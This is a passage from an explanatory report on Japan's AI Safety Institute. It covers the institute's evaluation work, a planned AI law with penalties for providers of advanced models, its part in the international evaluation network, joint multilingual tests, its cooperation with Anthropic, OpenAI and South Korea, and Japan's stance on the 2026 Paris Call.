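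Another objection is that companies following J-AISI's guides mostly evaluate their own systems and decide what is good enough. This may be acceptable for a leave chatbot, whose mistakes would mostly harm the company and its staff, but a catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders. Anthropic's Japanese arm told a government working group in November 2026 that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient", and supported clear rules and government supervision limited to the most advanced models. Google advised the same group against a rigid approach and against duties that apply before a model's release. The 日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site, reported both positions.

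The most serious objection is that J-AISI has done little testing of frontier models itself. One defence is that Japan would gain little by repeating tests that Britain and the United States already do. The dispute over British access has made this defence less convincing. If a close American ally with an established testing programme reportedly faces restrictions, Japan cannot count on receiving the results it needs.

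### Japan's moves in 2026

The Japanese government has begun to act on this weakness. The first AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025, called for technical evaluation of AI models and for J-AISI to roughly double its staff immediately. Three months later, J-AISI still had about 30 people.

In its March 2026 report, J-AISI said it planned to build a facility for third-party evaluation and then use it to evaluate the misuse of frontier AI. It also planned to collect information on AI incidents and share it with other agencies as part of its response to cyberattacks. According to a Cabinet Office slide, J-AISI's technical evaluations of models will draw on the government's AI guidelines, which include fairness, privacy and transparency. Its model testing may therefore remain broader than Britain's.

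By June 2026 the government was revising the Basic Plan. The draft stressed the growing danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. It proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. It also supported technology to detect AI-generated content, so the broader agenda remained. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, objected to the comment period of less than a week and asked for about a month.

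Japan's present AI law lets the government investigate and advise companies but contains no penalties. On 11 November 2026 officials proposed amending it to include safety duties for providers of AI above a certain level of ability, reporting to the state, and orders backed by penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

A week later the working group produced a fuller outline. The 日本時事新聞 describes its main features:

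- **Risks.** The duties concern AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI that could cause serious social disruption by behaving unexpectedly.
- **Companies.** They apply to providers whose AI could play a central part in such harm and has a certain level of use in Japan, including foreign providers. Firms that merely build such AI into their own services would probably have lighter duties.
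- **Reporting.** Providers must report serious harm and supply information when the government asks for it.
- **Penalties.** A company that neglects safety does not face punishment immediately. Penalties follow only if it fails to report or disobeys the government.
- **J-AISI.** The law would expand its role.

One reason the group gave for stronger powers was that some companies, which it did not name, had refused to cooperate with a government investigation under the existing law.

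The outline contains no technical threshold. Working group papers compared the European Union's AI Act, which presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, with American state laws that set the threshold at 10^26. A Japanese threshold based on computing power would be easy to apply, but it could miss a smaller model with dangerous abilities. A threshold based on abilities would require testing, which could become J-AISI's job.

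On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel presented an outline of the bill. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that the bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, a requirement apparently written with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The government wants to submit the bill to parliament soon. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) gives the proposed maximum penalties as a fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies and a year in prison for individuals.

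The bill would single out catastrophic risk, which J-AISI's definition does not. The working group rejected a general law on all AI risks and left matters such as bias and privacy to existing laws and guidelines. Japan would then have voluntary guidance for AI in general and binding duties for the most dangerous systems. J-AISI would work on both, although the November outline did not specify its new powers or whether it would receive models before release.

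## What part does Japan play in the international network?

J-AISI has few staff and limited access to frontier models, so it has much to gain from sharing test methods with other countries. It shares them mainly through the International Network, a group of national AI safety bodies that test models together. It also has agreements with two American developers, and in October 2026 it held its first technical workshop with South Korea's institute.

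### Five meetings and a new name

The Japan AI Safety Institute counts five meetings up to February 2026.

| Meeting | Main result |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | Members published a mission statement. |
| Paris, February 2025 | Members began sharing methods, mainly through joint tests. |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | Members released reports on the second and third joint tests. |
| San Diego, December 2025 | Members agreed on a new name. |
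| India, February 2026 | Members released a paper on points of consensus and open problems in evaluation. |

The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In San Diego it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" from its name. Britain and the United States had dropped the word from their own institutes' names earlier that year, but J-AISI kept it.

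The British government's announcement in December 2025 emphasised sharing best practice in measurement and evaluation. J-AISI similarly describes the network as moving from exchanging information to sharing concrete best practices, but gives no reason for the new name. One advantage of the name is that members can now cooperate without agreeing on what AI safety is. J-AISI can measure bias, Britain's AI Security Institute can measure hacking ability, and both count as measurement. But the name does not specify what members should measure first, and they differ most on that question.

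### The joint tests

In a joint test, several institutes evaluate the same model and compare their results. If their scores differ, the cause may be their methods rather than the model. An institute testing alone could easily miss this.

The second exercise covered methods for evaluating models in many languages, and the third covered agents. In May 2025, J-AISI presented the network's tests to Japanese researchers at a conference session it helped organise on safety measures for large models.

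Testing across languages matters to Japan because a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Japanese, and an institute that tests only in English would miss this. Language also affects grading. J-AISI's evaluation tool uses a second AI model to judge answers, and that model has to distinguish a polite Japanese refusal from a helpful reply.

This kind of testing is useful under both a narrow and a broad conception of AI safety. Safeguards against questions about weapons have to work in every language. A chatbot that serves Japanese speakers worse than English speakers also raises a fairness problem, and fairness is one of J-AISI's six key elements. But questions translated from English may miss cultural issues, such as a prejudice that is common only in Japan, so someone who knows the country has to write new ones.

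Joint tests also cannot cover everything J-AISI means by AI safety. Institutes can prompt a shared model about crime, private data or stereotypes, but they cannot check verifiability or data quality this way, because both depend on a company's own records.

J-AISI gets further practice in Singapore, where it regularly takes part in an international red-teaming challenge. It brought private Japanese security companies to the January 2026 round so they could learn the techniques too.

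### The February 2026 paper

Members released a paper in India that J-AISI calls "Consensus and Challenges on AI Evaluation". The whole network agreed to it, and one point of consensus is that evaluators should have a clear purpose.

This affects how a test should be built. The same questions about chemical weapons produce one score when a company tests its chatbot's filter and another when an institute turns off the safeguards to measure the underlying model, so neither score can be used in place of the other.

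Two recent studies of the open model GLM-5.2 illustrate the difficulty. The British institute found that it was only months behind frontier closed models at hacking. The Japan AI Safety Institute tested how well models develop code for cyberattacks and judged the ability of open models "limited". GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16, against 5.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The findings are compatible, because the British institute measured how quickly open models follow closed ones and the Japanese institute measured how well they do on a particular set of tasks. But a reader who saw only the words "limited" and "frontier" might think that the institutes disagreed.

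The Japanese study also shows that J-AISI's broad definition does not keep it from measuring dangerous abilities.

The companies that tried J-AISI's tool complained mainly that they did not know how much testing is enough, and a clear purpose does not settle that question. J-AISI concluded from the international discussions that it must work with others on problems that technology alone cannot solve. The heads of the institutes also discussed at the India meeting how the network should operate in future.

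### Crosswalks between Japanese and American guidance

Before the network first met, Japan had begun comparing its AI guidelines with American ones through crosswalks, which are documents that match the terms or contents of one set of guidelines with those of another. Hiramoto explained in *241205AI safety initiative in Japan* (2024), a set of J-AISI slides, that the Japan-US crosswalks compare the AI Guidelines for Business with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

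The first of the two crosswalks, released on 30 April 2024, covered terminology. The second covered contents and came out on 18 September, the same day as the first edition of J-AISI's evaluation guide.

Comparing terms first makes sense because two documents can use the same word for different things. An American reader who mistook the umbrella term AIセーフティ for the narrower 安全性 would underestimate how much a Japanese company had checked. Once the terms match, readers can compare the documents' guidance for companies and look for gaps. A company working in both countries could then reuse some of its evidence.

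NIST's framework is also broad, so the crosswalks connect two general guides to managing AI risks. They do not connect J-AISI's definition of AI safety with the security evaluations that the American institute now carries out. A match between two passages also cannot show that two evaluators would give the same system the same result.

J-AISI has since tried to turn the method into a standard procedure, which it calls a "resource crosswalk". The procedure would apply to evaluation datasets as well as guides, and would help people see where these resources agree and where they complement each other. In its March 2026 status report, J-AISI said it planned to publish a discussion paper on the procedure that month.

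International standards are another way to reach the same goal. Members of J-AISI's standards team have taken part in the international committee on AI standards, which is developing a framework for conformity assessment of AI systems. If countries adopted such a framework, a company could show that it had met a common requirement even where national guidelines were worded differently.

### Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

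J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025 and a second with OpenAI on 29 May 2026. J-AISI describes the purpose of the Anthropic memorandum as cooperation for a trusted AI ecosystem, and its account does not mention access to unreleased models.

These agreements give J-AISI a formal relationship with two leading developers. They are weak evidence that it can test new models as the British institute does.

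### The workshop with South Korea

Until recently, J-AISI's foreign partners were mainly the British and American institutes and American companies. On 8 and 9 October 2026, it held its first joint workshop with South Korea's AI safety institute. About 30 researchers and engineers took part, according to J-AISI.

On the first day, the Korean side presented its policy research and its evaluations of models and systems. The Japanese side described its business trials in healthcare, robotics, conformity assessment and data. Participants asked each other not only about technical matters but also about the background to the projects and the people involved.

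The second day concentrated on testing models. J-AISI presented JAI-Trust, a project to build Japanese benchmarks for the safety and security of generative AI. At a public event in May 2026, which nearly 500 people attended in person or online, eight groups reported on their parts of the project:

- bias
- risks from conversations with AI
- false information
- risks specific to particular fields
- jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards
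- leaks of information
- agents
- security

The list reflects J-AISI's broad conception of AI safety well. It includes separate groups for bias and conversation but none named after weapons or loss of control, though the groups on jailbreaks and agents could cover parts of both.

The two institutes then discussed how to evaluate models across languages and cultures. South Korea is a useful partner because it also has to test models in a language other than English. The Korean institute presented its work on multimodal red teaming, in which testers attack systems that handle images or sound as well as text. The detailed example in J-AISI's red-teaming guide is a text chatbot, so the Korean work could help supplement it.

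J-AISI called the workshop a valuable chance to develop a shared understanding of the problems. It announced no signed agreement or plan for joint tests. The workshop's stated aim was to lay the basis for continued exchange of information.

### Japan and the Paris Call

Japan's leaders connect AI safety with AI adoption in international settings, as they do at home. In *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit*, addressed to the summit in India, Takaichi (2026) called "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" essential to innovation.

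By November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was putting more weight on severe risks. Speaking online at a meeting hosted by the French government on 9 November, she warned that advanced AI posed new security challenges, including cyberattacks and loss of control. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that she called international cooperation essential, because the effects cross borders, and wanted countries to discuss innovation and risk together.

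The meeting produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but sources disagree on whether Japan signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) named the same six the next day. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that Takaichi had not signed. But Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, lists those six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

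Japan probably joined after the first list went out. According to the Canadian page, the declaration remained open to new endorsements, and the news reports may have relied on the early list. The Dutch text is also closer to the host's text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), because both include verification among the areas that need quick results and the Canadian text does not. Some doubt remains because the Dutch list omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, which the Canadian list includes.

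The declaration credits the Hiroshima process, which Japan started, but is much narrower in scope than J-AISI's definition of AI safety. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, CBRN misuse, growing autonomy and loss of control. They do not mention fairness or privacy. Japan can support the declaration without changing its own definition, but the declaration will do little to spread the rest of J-AISI's conception.

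The signatories also give the International Network a role in making evaluation methods and results easier to compare and access across regions. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols and benchmarking tools. J-AISI already publishes work of this kind. A standard format would make it easier to compare results such as those from Britain and Japan on GLM-5.2.

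The Next Web pointed out that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it.

Japan wants to host an AI summit soon. French President Emmanuel Macron has welcomed the plan, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of a 2026 Japanese-French statement. The two countries also agreed to start a high-level dialogue on AI and to deepen cooperation on the safety and security risks of AI models. They asked companies to work together on more diverse models, particularly ones that handle more languages.
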